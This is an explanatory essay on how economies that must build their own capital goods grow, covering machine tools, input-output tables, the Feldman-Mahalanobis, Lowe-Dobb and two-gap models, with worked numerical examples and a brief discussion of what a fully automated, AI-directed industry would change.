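# Building the machines that build machines in a closed economy

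## What are the machines that build machines, and what is a closed economy?

An economy can produce more when it has more machines, power stations and factory buildings. A country that cannot buy these abroad must make them itself, along with the machines needed to make them. Soviet and Indian planners worked on this problem between the 1920s and the 1960s. It has come up again with the prospect of AI-directed industry, in which AI systems plan and control production while robots and other machines do the physical work. In both settings, the question is what limits growth when few or no machines can come from outside.

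A capital good is a durable thing that people use to produce other things, such as a lathe, a power station or a factory building. *Capital as Embodied Knowledge* (Baetjer, 2000) repeats the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's phrase for capital goods, "the produced means of production". Farmland is not a capital good, because nobody produced it. Steel and electricity are not capital goods either, because production uses them up, and economists call them intermediate goods.

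A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal into parts, including parts for other machines and for machine tools. It is easily confused with a cutting tool, the small hard piece that touches the metal. The encyclopedia article *Machine Tools* compares the machine tool to an electric drill and the cutting tool to the drill bit. Bits wear out, so a workshop that could build drills but not bits would have to stop work when its last bit went blunt.

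A closed economy neither imports nor exports, so it must make everything it uses. No modern country fits this definition exactly, but the world as a whole does.

### From a shirt back to a lathe

A sewing machine stitches a cotton shirt from cloth that a power loom wove. The loom has steel shafts, gears and brackets. A lathe made the shafts by spinning steel bars against a cutting edge until they were round and the right diameter. A milling machine, which moves metal past a spinning cutter, made the flat faces and slots in the brackets.

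Making a shirt requires a loom, and making a loom requires a lathe, but making a lathe requires another lathe. A lathe has a spindle that holds and turns the work, a long screw that carries the cutting edge along the bar, and gears that connect the two. Another lathe turned that spindle and cut that screw, and the same is true of every lathe before it.

Craftsmen made the earliest machine tools with hand tools. According to Carlsson (1983), in *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective*, practically all machinery was wooden before about 1775, and even the new textile machines of the eighteenth century were largely wooden. Metalworking machinery came into use once iron was cheap enough to replace wood. David Wilkinson invented an engine lathe in the United States, as Henry Maudslay did in Britain, and used some of his lathes to make textile machines. But American firms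 in 1820 used virtually no machine tools, and Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, concludes that this lack slowed mechanization in textiles and engines and kept more sophisticated machines from becoming practical.

Lathes alone cannot reproduce themselves, because they also need iron and power. Carlsson describes how the three developed together. Steam engines gave ironmasters more power and increased the demand for iron, while machine tools made the iron more useful by cutting it to shape. He thinks James Watt's steam engine of 1775 would probably have failed without a new boring machine that could make its cylinder round enough. So it takes a group of industries to reproduce the machines. *A Theory of Economic Systems, Part 2*, a chapter from a study of how great powers rise and fall, calls the equipment of this group "reproduction machinery"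 and separates it from production machinery such as looms, tractors and trucks. Its list of reproduction machinery includes metalworking machines, steelmaking equipment, steam turbines and the machines that make semiconductors.

### Why a few metal-cutting operations serve many industries

An economy that makes everything for itself needs only a few kinds of machine tool, not a different kind for each product, because shaping metal comes down to a handful of operations: turning, drilling, boring, milling, planing and grinding. A rifle and a bicycle are very different products, but both contain round parts made by turning and flat parts made by milling.

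The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg built his account of American industry on this fact. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) uses "technological convergence" to mean that industries with unrelated products come to depend on the same production methods. The earliest bicycles in both the United States and England came out of sewing-machine plants. Albert Pope built his first "Columbia" in 1878 in a corner of the Weed Sewing Machine Company's works at Hartford. Toolmakers developed new turret lathes (lathes with several cutting tools on a revolving head) to form bicycle wheel hubs, and other firms then used them to machine crankpins for locomotives. The typewriter remained an unsolved problem until machinists at Remington, a gun manufacturer, worked on it. After 1900 the car industry became the largest customer for machine tools and bought 25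 to 30 percent of the output.

According to Thomson's figures, four kinds of machine made up nearly four fifths of the machine tools in American metalworking firms in 1930. The firms had about 1,050,000 machine tools, including 300,000 lathes, around 200,000 grinding machines, around 200,000 drilling machines and 120,000 milling machines.

In an economy that has to supply itself, a small machine-tool industry can equip a very large manufacturing sector. In 1929 the American machine-tool industry had 280 firms and 47,000 workers. Carlsson (1983), in *The Machine Tool Industry Problems and Prospects in an International Perspective*, calls the industry "tiny but crucial" because about half of all manufacturing industries depend on its machines. What its engineers learn for one customer also becomes available to the next. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, treats this shared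 pool of knowledge as one of Rosenberg's main ideas and applies it to computing.

A small market makes it hard for machinery makers to specialise. Until roughly 1840, Rosenberg notes, American makers each produced a wide range of machines for customers nearby, because machinery was expensive to transport. Specialist makers multiplied only when railways opened up a national market. British visitors in the 1850s found the same works making locomotives, mill gearing and spinning machinery, and one reason they gave was that demand for a single product could not always keep a large works busy. A small closed economy would have this problem permanently, because it would need nearly every kind of machine but only a few of each.

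### Reading an input–output table

Tracing one shirt is easy, but an economy has thousands of products, and each depends on many others. An input–output table records these dependencies by showing how much each industry buys from every other to produce its output. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The table below describes an invented closed economy with three industries, in millions of dollars a year.

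| Seller | Bought by steel | Bought by machines | Bought by food | Bought by households | Added to the stock of machines | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 10 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Machines | 30 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 150 |
| Food | 0 | 0 | 50 | 250 | 0 | 300 |
| Wages and profits | 60 | 60 | 190 | | | |
| Total cost | 100 | 150 | 300 | | | |

A column gives an industry's recipe. To make $150 million of machines, the machine industry buys $70 million of steel and $20 million of machines, and pays $60 million in wages and profits. A row gives an industry's customers. Steelmakers take $30 million of the machines, the machine industry itself takes $20 million and farms take $40 million, all to replace equipment that has worn out. The remaining $60 million of machines enlarges the stock. (Official tables are less tidy: they record purchases of durable equipment separately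 from purchases of intermediate goods.)

The machine industry buys the $20 million of machines from itself because it needs machines, such as lathes, to make machines. There is also a longer loop, since making machines takes steel and making steel takes machines. Suppose the economy wants to add another $100 million of machines a year to its stock. Going by the recipes, the machine industry must use about $47 million of steel and $13 million of machines to make them. Making that steel wears out $14 million of machines, and replacing those takes more steel. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total comes to about $141 million of extra machines and $73 million of extra steel. A country that imports can stop the sequence at any point by buying steel or machines from abroad, but a closed economy must make the full amount itself.

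The calculation assumes that recipes stay fixed, so doubling the output takes double the inputs. This can work well over a few years. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The assumption is much weaker over decades, or through a change as large as the removal of human workers. The American table that Binder uses covers 402 industries and describes production methods from 2017.

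### Growth rate and doubling time

A growth rate is the amount added in a year divided by the amount at the start. American metalworking firms had 300,000 lathes in 1930, and American machine-tool makers had built 24,000 the year before. If no lathe had worn out or gone abroad, the stock would have been growing by 24,000 ÷ 300,000, or 8 percent a year. Nine years of growth at that rate multiplies the stock by 1.08⁹, which is almost exactly 2, so the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is nine years.

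A shortcut for finding the doubling time is to divide 0.69 by the continuous growth rate, the rate that applies when additions arrive throughout the year and start contributing at once. A yearly increase of 8 percent corresponds to a continuous rate of 7.7 percent, and 0.69 ÷ 0.077 again gives nine years.

Lathes did wear out, so the real stock grew more slowly than this. It could have grown faster if car factories, which took a quarter or more of the machine tools, had left more of them for firms that built lathes. There would then have been fewer cars at first but more lathes every year afterwards. The Feldman–Mahalanobis model, named after the Soviet economist Grigory Feldman and the Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, is about how far to take this trade-off.

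### Three ways to be short of machines

A country may plan as if its economy were closed even when it trades. India traded with other countries, but the model behind its 1956 five-year plan left out trade and treated capital as the only scarce resource. In that model, the capacity of the country's own machine-building industry limits growth, and the planner's main decision is where to put the new machines. In the invented table, this means deciding how to divide the $60 million among steel, machines and food.

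A small country that buys its machines on world markets, as Taiwan and South Korea did, can begin growing without a machine-tool industry. It can sell shirts and buy lathes with the proceeds, so owning looms lets it acquire lathes almost as reliably as owning lathes would. It is limited instead by its supply of foreign currency, which depends on what it can sell abroad.

An industry might also become so large that no outside supplier remains, though no such industry exists. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen if AI could do all the work that people do, which he says current systems are not close to doing. He concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If an automated industry made 1 percent of the world's machines and doubled its output every year while everyone else's stayed the same, after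 seven years it would make more machines than the rest of the world combined. It could still buy from outside, but those purchases would meet a shrinking share of its needs.

Growth on that scale would invalidate the best argument against the closed-economy planners, which was that a country should sell what it makes well and buy its machines from those who make them better. That argument assumes that someone can supply the machines. This is a safe assumption for a small country, whose orders are tiny relative to what the world's machine builders produce, but not for an industry larger than all of its suppliers.

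Rich countries today have little use for a burst of machine building because they lack the workers to staff new factories. Binder points out that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If robots did the work, most of the wages in the invented table would be spent on more machines instead, and the supply of machines would again limit how fast the economy could grow. Mahalanobis assumed something similar about India, where workers were plentiful but machines were scarce. Binder's model of the changeover even includes an imaginary planner who divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. He expects the machine tools needed to build robots to be scarce at first.

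An automated industry would start small, however, and could buy bearings, chips and lathes from existing firms. For some years it would be more like Taiwan than a closed economy. How much harder growth would become as it outgrew those firms depends partly on its closure. Closure is the share of what an industry needs to copy itself that it makes itself, measured by weight, number of parts or value.

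## How does the Feldman–Mahalanobis model work?

The Feldman–Mahalanobis model describes a closed economy, which is the easiest case to analyse, with one sector making capital goods and another making consumer goods. Each year, planners decide how much of the new equipment to use for making more equipment, and the model shows how long people must wait for higher consumption as a result. The economy cannot keep growing faster than its capital-goods sector can expand using its own output, however little people consume.

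### From Marx's two departments to Feldman's two sectors

Karl Marx divided production into two departments, one for means of production and one for consumer goods, to work out what each must supply to the other for an economy to keep going or expand. Grigory Feldman started from this division in *National Income and Its Growth* (Feldman, 1928), a report to Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee. He wanted to find out how fast consumption could grow, given how an economy divides its capital between the two kinds of production.

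Marx's departments were awkward for this purpose because they put a spinning mill under means of production, since yarn is an input, and a weaving mill under consumer goods, even when both are in the same factory. Feldman instead sorted production by its purpose. His consumer-goods sector contains everything needed to keep consumption at its present level, including raw materials and the replacement of worn-out equipment. His capital-goods sector contains what adds to the stock of capital or replaces obsolete equipment. In the invented input–output table above, the $60 million of machines added to the stock is the output of the capital-goods sector. The $40 million of machines that replace worn-out farm equipment counts towards the consumer-goods sector, along with the food. The consumer-goods sector could therefore carry on by itself at a constant level, and the economy needs the capital-goods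 sector only to grow or modernise.

Mahalanobis published a model very similar to Feldman's in *Some observations on the process of growth of national income* (1953). He arrived at it independently, according to Weitzman (1971) in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*. Western economists learned of Feldman's work mainly through *A Soviet model of growth* (Domar, 1957), which connected it with the growth theory of the time. By then Mahalanobis had used his version to prepare India's 1956 plan.

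### What the model assumes

The economy is closed. Planners can assign new capital to either sector, but they cannot move it to the other once it is installed. Feldman's example was that nobody can build a rolling mill with a weaving loom or adapt a rolling mill to make cloth.

The model assumes that labour is never scarce. Feldman declined to discuss labour because he considered it available "in any quantity and composition". Workers who move into the capital-goods sector need food and clothing, so the model also requires that wage goods never run short.

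The output of capital goods determines the amount of investment. If the capital goods sector makes ten lathes, the economy invests ten lathes, regardless of how much households wanted to save. In the model, both sectors work at full capacity, prices do not change, and each new unit of capital in a sector adds the same amount to yearly output.

### Deriving the growth rate

Let I be this year's output of capital goods and C this year's output of consumer goods. Planners send a share λk of the new capital goods back to the capital-goods sector and the rest, 1 − λk, to the consumer-goods sector. A unit of new capital adds βk to yearly output in the capital-goods sector and βc in the consumer-goods sector.

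The capital-goods sector receives λkI of new equipment this year, so next year it produces βkλkI more than before. As a fraction of I, the increase is λkβk. Since the same thing happens every year, investment grows at the constant rate λkβk:

Iₜ = I₀(1 + λkβk)ᵗ

The consumer-goods sector receives (1 − λk)I, so next year's consumption is higher by βc(1 − λk)I. Consumption in any later year is therefore its starting level plus all the yearly increases up to then. Because investment grows at a constant rate, the increases form a geometric series, and they add up to:

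Cₜ = C₀ + βc(1 − λk)I₀ × [(1 + λkβk)ᵗ − 1] ÷ (λkβk)

If planners choose a higher λk, the yearly increase in consumption is smaller at first, because of the factor 1 − λk, but it grows faster.

The technology does not determine λk. In a letter to Mahalanobis, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1954) counted five unknowns in the model (income, consumption, total investment and investment in each of the two sectors) but only four equations. Mahalanobis had supplied the fifth by fixing the share of investment that each sector receives.

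### A worked example

Suppose an economy starts with investment of 10 and consumption of 90. Each unit of new capital raises annual output by 0.2 in the capital-goods sector and by 0.3 in the consumer-goods sector. If planners allocate 10 percent of new capital goods to the capital-goods sector, investment grows at 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent a year. If they allocate 30 percent, it grows at 6 percent.

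| Year | Consumption, λk = 0.1 | Consumption, λk = 0.3 | Investment, λk = 0.1 | Investment, λk = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 104.1 | 101.8 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 7 | 110.1 | 107.6 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 119.6 | 117.7 | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| 13 | 129.6 | 129.7 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 155.6 | 167.2 | 14.9 | 32.1 |
| 30 | 199.5 | 256.0 | 18.1 | 57.4 |

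Consumption is lower under the 30 percent policy until year 13, when it catches up, and higher after that. The shortfall is fairly small, peaking at a little over 2 percent in year 7, and consumption rises every year under both policies. Total consumption since the start catches up in year 19.

With still higher shares, the wait gets longer. At λk = 0.9, investment grows 18 percent a year, but consumption is only 97 after ten years and does not overtake consumption under the 30 percent policy until year 27. At λk = 1, investment grows 20 percent a year, equal to βk, and consumption stays at 90 for as long as the policy lasts. Investment cannot grow faster than this because all new capital goods already go back to the capital-goods sector, and each unit adds only 0.2 to that sector's annual output.

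A higher share of investment in the capital-goods sector eventually gives more consumption, as long as the share is below 1. Planners therefore cannot choose a share using the model alone. They also have to decide how much consumption now is worth giving up for more later.

### How the existing capital stock limits steady growth

Feldman approached the same trade-off through the stock of capital rather than the division of new investment. In the example, the capital-goods sector starts with 50 units of capital (output of 10 at 0.2 per unit), and the consumer-goods sector starts with 300 (output of 90 at 0.3 per unit). For both sectors to grow at the same rate, planners must divide new capital in the same proportion as existing capital, so one seventh goes to the capital-goods sector. The whole economy then grows at 0.2 ÷ 7, or about 2.9 percent a year. Steady growth of 6 percent requires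 the capital-goods sector to hold 30 percent of all capital, about twice its initial share. At λk = 0.3, the economy moves towards that structure, and consumption growth rises from 2.3 percent a year towards 6 percent.

If r is the ratio of capital in the capital-goods sector to capital in the consumer-goods sector, the steady growth rate equals βk × r ÷ (1 + r). A ratio of 1 gives half the maximum rate, and a ratio of 2 gives two thirds. Feldman concluded that raising the ratio is particularly effective only up to about 1 or 2.

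Ellman (2018), in *Fel'dman, Grigorii*, notes that economists regard Feldman as the father of the "heavy industry first" strategy. But Feldman wanted planners to get more out of existing capital first, for example by running factories for several shifts, and then to enlarge the capital-goods sector. In a rough example, he asked what it would take to double the growth of consumption from 8.1 to 16.2 percent a year. Using the consumer-goods sector's capital 8.1 percent more intensively would require extra stocks worth 1.6 percent of that capital, while enlarging the capital-goods sector would require new capital worth 30 percent of it. The comparison overstates the advantage of more intensive use, because a larger capital-goods sector keeps raising growth, whereas more intensive use raises it only in the year when it happens, and a factory already working three shifts cannot add another.

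### Mahalanobis's four-sector version

Planners can use the two-sector model to calculate a growth rate, but not how many jobs the investment will create, which mattered a great deal in India. In a 1955 paper in the statistical journal *Sankhya*, Mahalanobis kept the capital-goods sector and split the consumer-goods sector into three: factory-made consumer goods, goods from farms and small household industries, and services such as health and education. He gave each sector two coefficients, the extra yearly output per rupee invested and the investment needed to employ one person.

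| Sector | Extra yearly output per rupee invested | Investment per worker (rupees) | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital goods | 0.20 | 20,000 | 33% |
| Factory consumer goods | 0.35 | 8,750 | 17% |
| Household industry and farming | 1.25 | 2,500 | 21% |
| Services | 0.45 | 3,750 | 29% |

Mahalanobis fixed the capital-goods sector's share of investment at one third in advance. The other three shares had to bring the total to 100 percent and make an investment of 56 billion rupees over five years produce 29 billion rupees of extra yearly income and 11 million jobs. These three conditions determine the three shares, which are shown in the last column of the table.

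The resulting plan relies heavily on household industry and farming, which receive 21 percent of the investment but provide about half of the extra income and 4.7 million of the jobs. The capital-goods sector receives a third of the investment and employs fewer than a million people. Mahalanobis was in effect using handlooms and farms to supply jobs and consumer goods with little investment, while steel and machinery took the largest share of the capital.

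According to Katano in *Book Reviews*, the economist Ryutaro Komiya objected that the model does not maximise anything. The coefficients support his objection, because moving a rupee from factories to household industry would raise both output and employment. By these figures, factories should receive nothing. That would be absurd, since people want some factory goods, but the model contains no information about what people want to buy.

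Amartya Sen tried to add that information by making demand for each kind of consumer good depend on people's incomes, which added three equations. Even after dropping the fixed share of one third, Sen had fourteen equations for twelve unknowns, so planners could no longer set the targets for income and jobs in advance. Katano's review goes further. Once spending habits and the productivity of investment are given, they determine the division of investment and hence the growth path, leaving planners no choice. Planners can choose λk only if they can stop people from spending their incomes as they would like.

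Mahalanobis tested the two-sector model against India's actual national income. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he explains that he had originally chosen the investment shares to make the economy grow at about 5 percent a year. National income at the start of the 1956 plan was 108.0 billion rupees, of which 9.8 percent went into investment. The capital-goods sector received 36 percent of this investment, and βk and βc came out at 0.11 and 0.53. With these numbers, Mahalanobis calculated an income of 129.7 billion rupees for 1960–61, compared with an actual figure of 130.1 billion.

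The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the calculation uses the ratios that the plan actually achieved. In the 1955 draft, Mahalanobis had used 0.20 and 0.67, with a third of investment going to capital goods. With those values, the same formula gives about 139 billion rupees. The draft therefore implied growth of just over 5 percent a year, but the economy grew by 3.8 percent. He cautioned that the two sets of ratios are not strictly comparable, since the government changed many of the targets between the draft and the plan. Still, βk was little more than half its assumed value, and growth depends on it directly. If βk is 0.11 instead of 0.2 in the worked example, the 30 percent policy overtakes the 10 percent policy in year 23 instead of year 13.

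### Machine tools as a third sector

The two-sector model treats all capital goods as interchangeable until someone installs them. A planner can therefore use the year's new equipment to make more equipment, even if it consists of looms. Lowe (1955), in *Structural Analysis of Real Capital Formation*, removed this difficulty by splitting the capital-goods sector into one part that makes machines for the consumer-goods industries and another that makes machines for both parts of the capital-goods sector.

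Halevi (2016), in *Lowe, Dobb and Hicks*, explains the arrangement with machine tools, tractors and corn. Machine tools can make tractors or more machine tools, but tractors can only grow corn. Machine tools are therefore the only goods in the economy that can reproduce themselves.

An example shows how this limits growth. Suppose each unit of machine tools can make 0.3 units of new machine tools a year, and a tenth of all machine tools wear out each year. Just to keep the stock constant, the economy needs one unit making machine tools for every two making tractors. To grow at 5 percent a year it needs equal numbers of each, and to grow at 10 percent it needs two making machine tools for every one making tractors. At 20 percent no machine tools would be left to make tractors. The ceiling is the rate at which machine tools reproduce, 30 percent, minus the 10 percent that wear out. (In symbols,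 if α is the rate of reproduction, u the rate of wear and g the growth rate, the ratio of the two groups is (u + g) ÷ (α − u − g).)

Speeding up growth is harder in Lowe's model than in Feldman's two-sector model. To enlarge the machine-tool sector, planners have to hold back replacement machine tools from the tractor factories. Tractor output then falls, farmers cannot replace all their worn-out tractors, and the corn harvest shrinks. Consumption can therefore fall until the new machine tools have produced enough tractors, whereas in Feldman's model it at worst stops rising, because the consumer-goods sector replaces its own worn-out equipment.

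The British economist Maurice Dobb adapted Lowe's model to poor countries that were planning their growth. He assumed that equipment lasts forever, so planners could move machine tools from making tractors to making machine tools without reducing consumption. But he dropped the assumption that wage goods, such as food and clothing, are plentiful. Industrial workers must receive at least a minimum wage in these goods, so the surplus of consumer goods limits how many people can work in the capital-goods industries. Suppose the consumer-goods sector produces 100 units, its own workers consume 70 of them, and each worker elsewhere needs one unit. Then only 30 people can make machines, however many are unemployed. The country can make more machines only if it produces more wage goods or finds ways to make machines with less labour. Economists call the three-sector version the Lowe–Dobb model.

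### What changes if capital can move

Planners can, in effect, move some capital from one sector to the other by redirecting what it supplies. Weitzman pointed out that a railway can carry construction materials as easily as flour, and that a power station's electricity can run machines that cut metal or machines that sew shoes.

Weitzman worked out the best policy for the two-sector model, assuming that planners care about consumption at every date but discount the future. The planners inherit a saving rate from the old economy and usually want a higher one. In that case, the best policy is to put all new capital goods into the capital-goods sector until the economy reaches the desired saving rate, and then let both sectors grow together.

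To see the effect of timing, suppose the planners in the worked example set λk at 1 for five years and at 0.3 from then on. Consumption stays at 90 for those five years, while the steady 30 percent policy would have raised it to 102 by the end of them. But the burst of investment raises the output of capital goods from 10 to almost 25, and consumption overtakes the steady policy in year 10. By year 13 it is about 142 instead of 130. The numbers given by Weitzman's rule depend on how heavily the planners discount the future, and may differ from these.

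He then added a third sector for raw materials, fuel, electricity and transport, which both of the other sectors use. Planners who wanted to raise investment quickly could now move electricity and freight from consumer goods to investment, leaving some bakeries and clothing factories idle. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the capital behind consumer goods is in the shared industries. Freeing one rouble's worth of raw materials means giving up two roubles' worth of consumption if the share is half, and ten roubles' worth if it is a tenth.

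Weitzman derived a threshold for the starting saving rate, above which planners should leave the raw materials where they are. If people value a given percentage rise in consumption equally at every level, the threshold s′ satisfies s′ ÷ (1 − s′) = s\* ÷ (1 − s\*) × a^(1/s\*), where s\* is the desired saving rate and a is the shared fraction. In his example, the starting rate is 5 percent, the desired rate is 30 percent and the shared fraction is one half. The threshold is then about 4 percent, so the planners should not move anything and the two-sector model gives the right answer. Weitzman thought this was the usual case in poor countries, where people mostly consume food, clothing and housing, and he called Feldman's story "a good parable".

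However, the conclusion is sensitive to the shared fraction. If that fraction is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 7 percent, and planners starting from 5 percent should shift raw materials after all. Weitzman described his own calculation as casual playing with numbers. Still, it shows that the two-sector model can be useful even when capital can be moved, as long as moving it means giving up a lot of consumption.

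### What the model assumes about saving

In a closed economy with constant ratios, investment grows at λkβk, and no policy can keep it growing faster than βk. This arithmetic does not explain why people would save enough to carry out the plan. According to UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation, the model implicitly assumes that the system would generate the savings to pay for the growing supply of capital goods.

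Katano, in *Some Characteristics of Professor Mahalanobis' Growth Model*, calculated how much saving each policy requires. Of each year's increase in income, λkβk comes from capital goods and (1 − λk)βc from consumer goods, both per unit of investment. Nobody can consume the extra capital goods, so the share of additional income that people must save is:

s = λkβk ÷ [λkβk + (1 − λk)βc]

In the worked example, people initially save 10 percent of their income. Under the 10 percent policy, they need to save only 6.9 percent of any additional income, so saving becomes easier. Under the 30 percent policy, they must save 22 percent of it, and at λk = 1 they must save all of it. Planners who choose λk therefore also choose a saving rate. They could instead start with the saving rate people will accept and calculate λk from it.

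The saving the model requires can be defended on the ground that a closed economy always saves as much as it invests, whatever people intended. If its factories make lathes instead of shirts, people have fewer shirts to buy. But households that want to spend more than the available consumer goods are worth will bid up prices, and the model leaves out price changes. The government has to tax away the extra income, hold down wages or ration goods. Otherwise, inflation will cut consumption by reducing what wages can buy.

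Consumption per worker can fall substantially even as total consumption grows. Suppose that a unit of output takes the same amount of labour in both sectors and that productivity does not improve. Consumption per worker then starts at 0.90 in the example. Under the 30 percent policy it falls to 0.86 by year 13 and 0.82 by year 30, because the number of workers grows faster than total consumption, which nearly triples by year 30. At λk = 1, consumption per worker falls to 0.59 within ten years. New workers who were previously unemployed may still be better off, but those who already had jobs are worse off unless productivity rises.

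Feldman knew that a larger capital-goods workforce would consume more unless productivity rose or wages fell, but he left wages out when he applied his method to the Soviet Five-Year Plan in *The Analytical Method of Constructing Perspective Plans* (Feldman, 1929). In one variant, investment rose in about four years from 24 to 72 percent of consumption, or from 19 to 42 percent of national income. He argued that wages concerned only how classes divide the national income, and that consumption would grow many times faster than it ever had in any country. But that forecast rested on the same assumptions about capital and labour as the rest of the plan, so it could not show that workers would have enough to eat while the new factories were being built.

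An industry staffed by robots would avoid most of this wage problem, but robots are capital goods too. The capital-goods sector would have to build a robot for each job that Feldman and Mahalanobis expected an unemployed person to fill, and the extra capital per unit of output would lower βk.

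## When does building machines at home beat importing them?

The Feldman–Mahalanobis model leaves out trade, but India in 1956 could sell tea and cloth abroad and spend the money on foreign lathes. If it could have bought as many lathes as it liked, the size of its own machine-building industry would hardly have limited its investment. The usual defence is that a country can trade and still be unable to import more. If its export earnings cannot grow and nobody will lend or give it more foreign currency, its imports of machines cannot keep growing, so any lasting growth in investment has to come from machines made at home. Economists call the belief that export earnings cannot grow much "export pessimism", and they call the resulting limit on investment a "foreign-exchange constraint".

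Suppose a country imports all its machines and wants its investment in them to grow by 6 percent a year. If its export earnings stay the same, its own factories must supply half of its new machines by year 12 and more than four fifths by year 30, when it will be close to a closed economy.

Sen and Raj (1961), in *Alternative Patterns of Growth under Conditions of Stagnant Export Earnings*, modelled a country whose export earnings do not grow. They started from Mahalanobis's model and kept its rule that installed equipment stays in its sector, but treated intermediate goods separately. They then calculated how the economy would develop under several policies.

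### What a fixed sum of foreign currency can buy

A country short of cloth can spend its foreign currency on cloth, yarn for its existing looms, more looms, machine tools to make looms, or machine tools to make more machine tools. Machine tools take longer than imported cloth to relieve the shortage, because they must first make looms, but they can keep making looms long after the cloth has worn out. Bardhan (1971) studied the same choice in *Optimum Growth and Allocation of Foreign Exchange*, using grain, tractors and machine tools. Each way of dividing the currency gives a different path of consumption, because planners cannot undo an investment.

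An invented example shows how long the wait can be. A country has 100 a year to spend abroad, spread evenly over the year. It has enough steel and workers at home, and nothing wears out. It can buy looms, or it can buy machine tools that each make looms worth 20% of the tool's own value every year. It can also buy machine tools and use half of them to make looms and the other half to make more machine tools at the same rate.

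| Year | Looms, if the country buys looms | Looms, if it buys machine tools to make looms | Looms, if half the machine tools make machine tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 149 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 718 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 2,250 | 1,982 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,389 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 16,086 |

A country that buys machine tools has 10 worth of looms after a year, compared with 100 if it had bought looms instead. By year 5 it owns 500 worth of machine tools, which make looms as fast as it could have bought them. Its stock of looms catches up in year 10. Its total cloth production since the start catches up later, in year 15, because it has to make up for the cloth it did not weave in the early years.

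F is the foreign currency spent each year, and v is a machine tool's yearly output as a share of its value. After t years, the country has looms worth Ft if it buys looms and vFt² ÷ 2 if it buys machine tools to make them. These are equal when t = 2 ÷ v. F cancels out, so a country with twice the export earnings would wait just as long. The wait depends heavily on how productive the machine tools are, and is 10 years if v is 0.2 but 20 years if v is 0.1. Matthews (1980), in *The Techno-Economic Development of the Indian Machine Tool Industry*, argues that Soviet planners understood that making machine tools efficiently would save capital in every industry that used them. The planners standardised parts, had factories specialise and kept production runs long.

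When machine tools also make machine tools, growth compounds. The third policy is the slowest at first, but it overtakes buying looms in year 13 and the second policy in year 18. In a more extreme version, the country spends ten years making only machine tools and then switches them all to making looms. It would have almost 3,200 of machine tools and no new looms in year 10, but would overtake buying looms less than two years later.

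### The cost of waiting

Whether these waits are acceptable depends on what people do in the meantime. At a conference where Mahalanobis defended his approach, another participant pointed out that a country building a fertilizer plant must import fertilizer, and perhaps grain, until the plant is finished. The participant argued that planners should count these imports as part of the programme's cost. Mahalanobis replied that it made no sense to wait indefinitely for a true optimum, and that India was importing food because its people were hungry. His reply explains why he did not want to delay, but it does not answer the objection. In the example, any currency spent on imported cloth cannot be spent on machine tools, which postpones the catch-up further.

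Suppose a machine tool makes looms worth a fraction v of its own price each year, and planners discount later looms at a rate r each year. A machine tool that never wears out is then worth v ÷ r times as much as a loom of the same price, so planners should buy it if v is greater than r. If machine tools wear out, v must exceed r plus the rate of wear. For example, if planners discount the future at 8 percent a year and machine tools wear out at 5 percent a year, a machine tool has to make looms worth more than 13 percent of its price each year. A country that makes machinery badly may fail this test even if its exports are stagnant.

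Machines built at home may also need imported parts. Suppose every 100 worth of home-built looms requires 30 worth of foreign steel and bearings. The second policy then catches up in about year 13 instead of year 10, and the country can never make more than 333 worth of looms a year, because at that output the parts take all its foreign currency.

### How saving and foreign currency both limit investment

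In the 1960s the American economist Hollis Chenery and his co-authors developed the "two-gap" model, in which saving and foreign currency each limit investment. A country must save enough to pay for its investment, or receive the difference from abroad. It must also have enough foreign currency to import the machines it cannot make. It can invest only as much as the tighter limit allows.

If S is what people are willing to save, E is export earnings, N is the cost of essential imports such as fuel, A is aid or loans from abroad, and m is the imported share of investment, the two limits are:

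I ≤ S + A

I ≤ (E − N + A) ÷ m

Suppose people are willing to save 120, exports earn 60, essential imports cost 30, and 40 percent of investment consists of imported machines. Without aid, saving would allow investment of 120, but the 30 of foreign currency left after essential imports allows only 30 ÷ 0.4, or 75. The other 45 that people are willing to save could not be invested, and the result would be idle factories and lower incomes. The national accounts would not show this 45, because they always record saving as equal to investment plus the trade surplus.

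In this situation, each additional dollar of aid allows $2.50 of investment, because it buys the 40 percent that the country cannot make. Once aid reaches 30 and investment reaches 150, saving becomes the tighter limit, and another dollar of aid adds only one dollar of investment.

Building machines at home would also help. If the country cut the imported share of investment from 40 to 25 percent, it could invest 120 without aid. Cutting the share below 25 percent would not raise investment further until people saved more. The two-gap model therefore supports building machines at home only while foreign currency limits investment more tightly than saving does. The two limits may also affect each other, since Mohammad points out in *Trade, Growth and Income Redistribution* that trade changes the distribution of income, and with it how much people save.

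India's third five-year plan, which began in 1961, was based on similar reasoning. *Contributions to Indian Economic Analysis*, a survey by Bhagwati and Chakravarty (1969) for the American Economic Association, describes the aim as using foreign aid to build heavy industry, which would eventually let India grow without aid. The survey cites the economist Sengupta, who found little evidence that planners took this aim seriously, since they kept postponing the date when aid would stop.

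### The case for exporting more

In the two-gap example, the country could also solve its problem by exporting another 18 of cloth, which would let it buy the additional machines it needs and invest the full 120. People were already willing to save that much, so they would not have to give up anything they wanted to keep.

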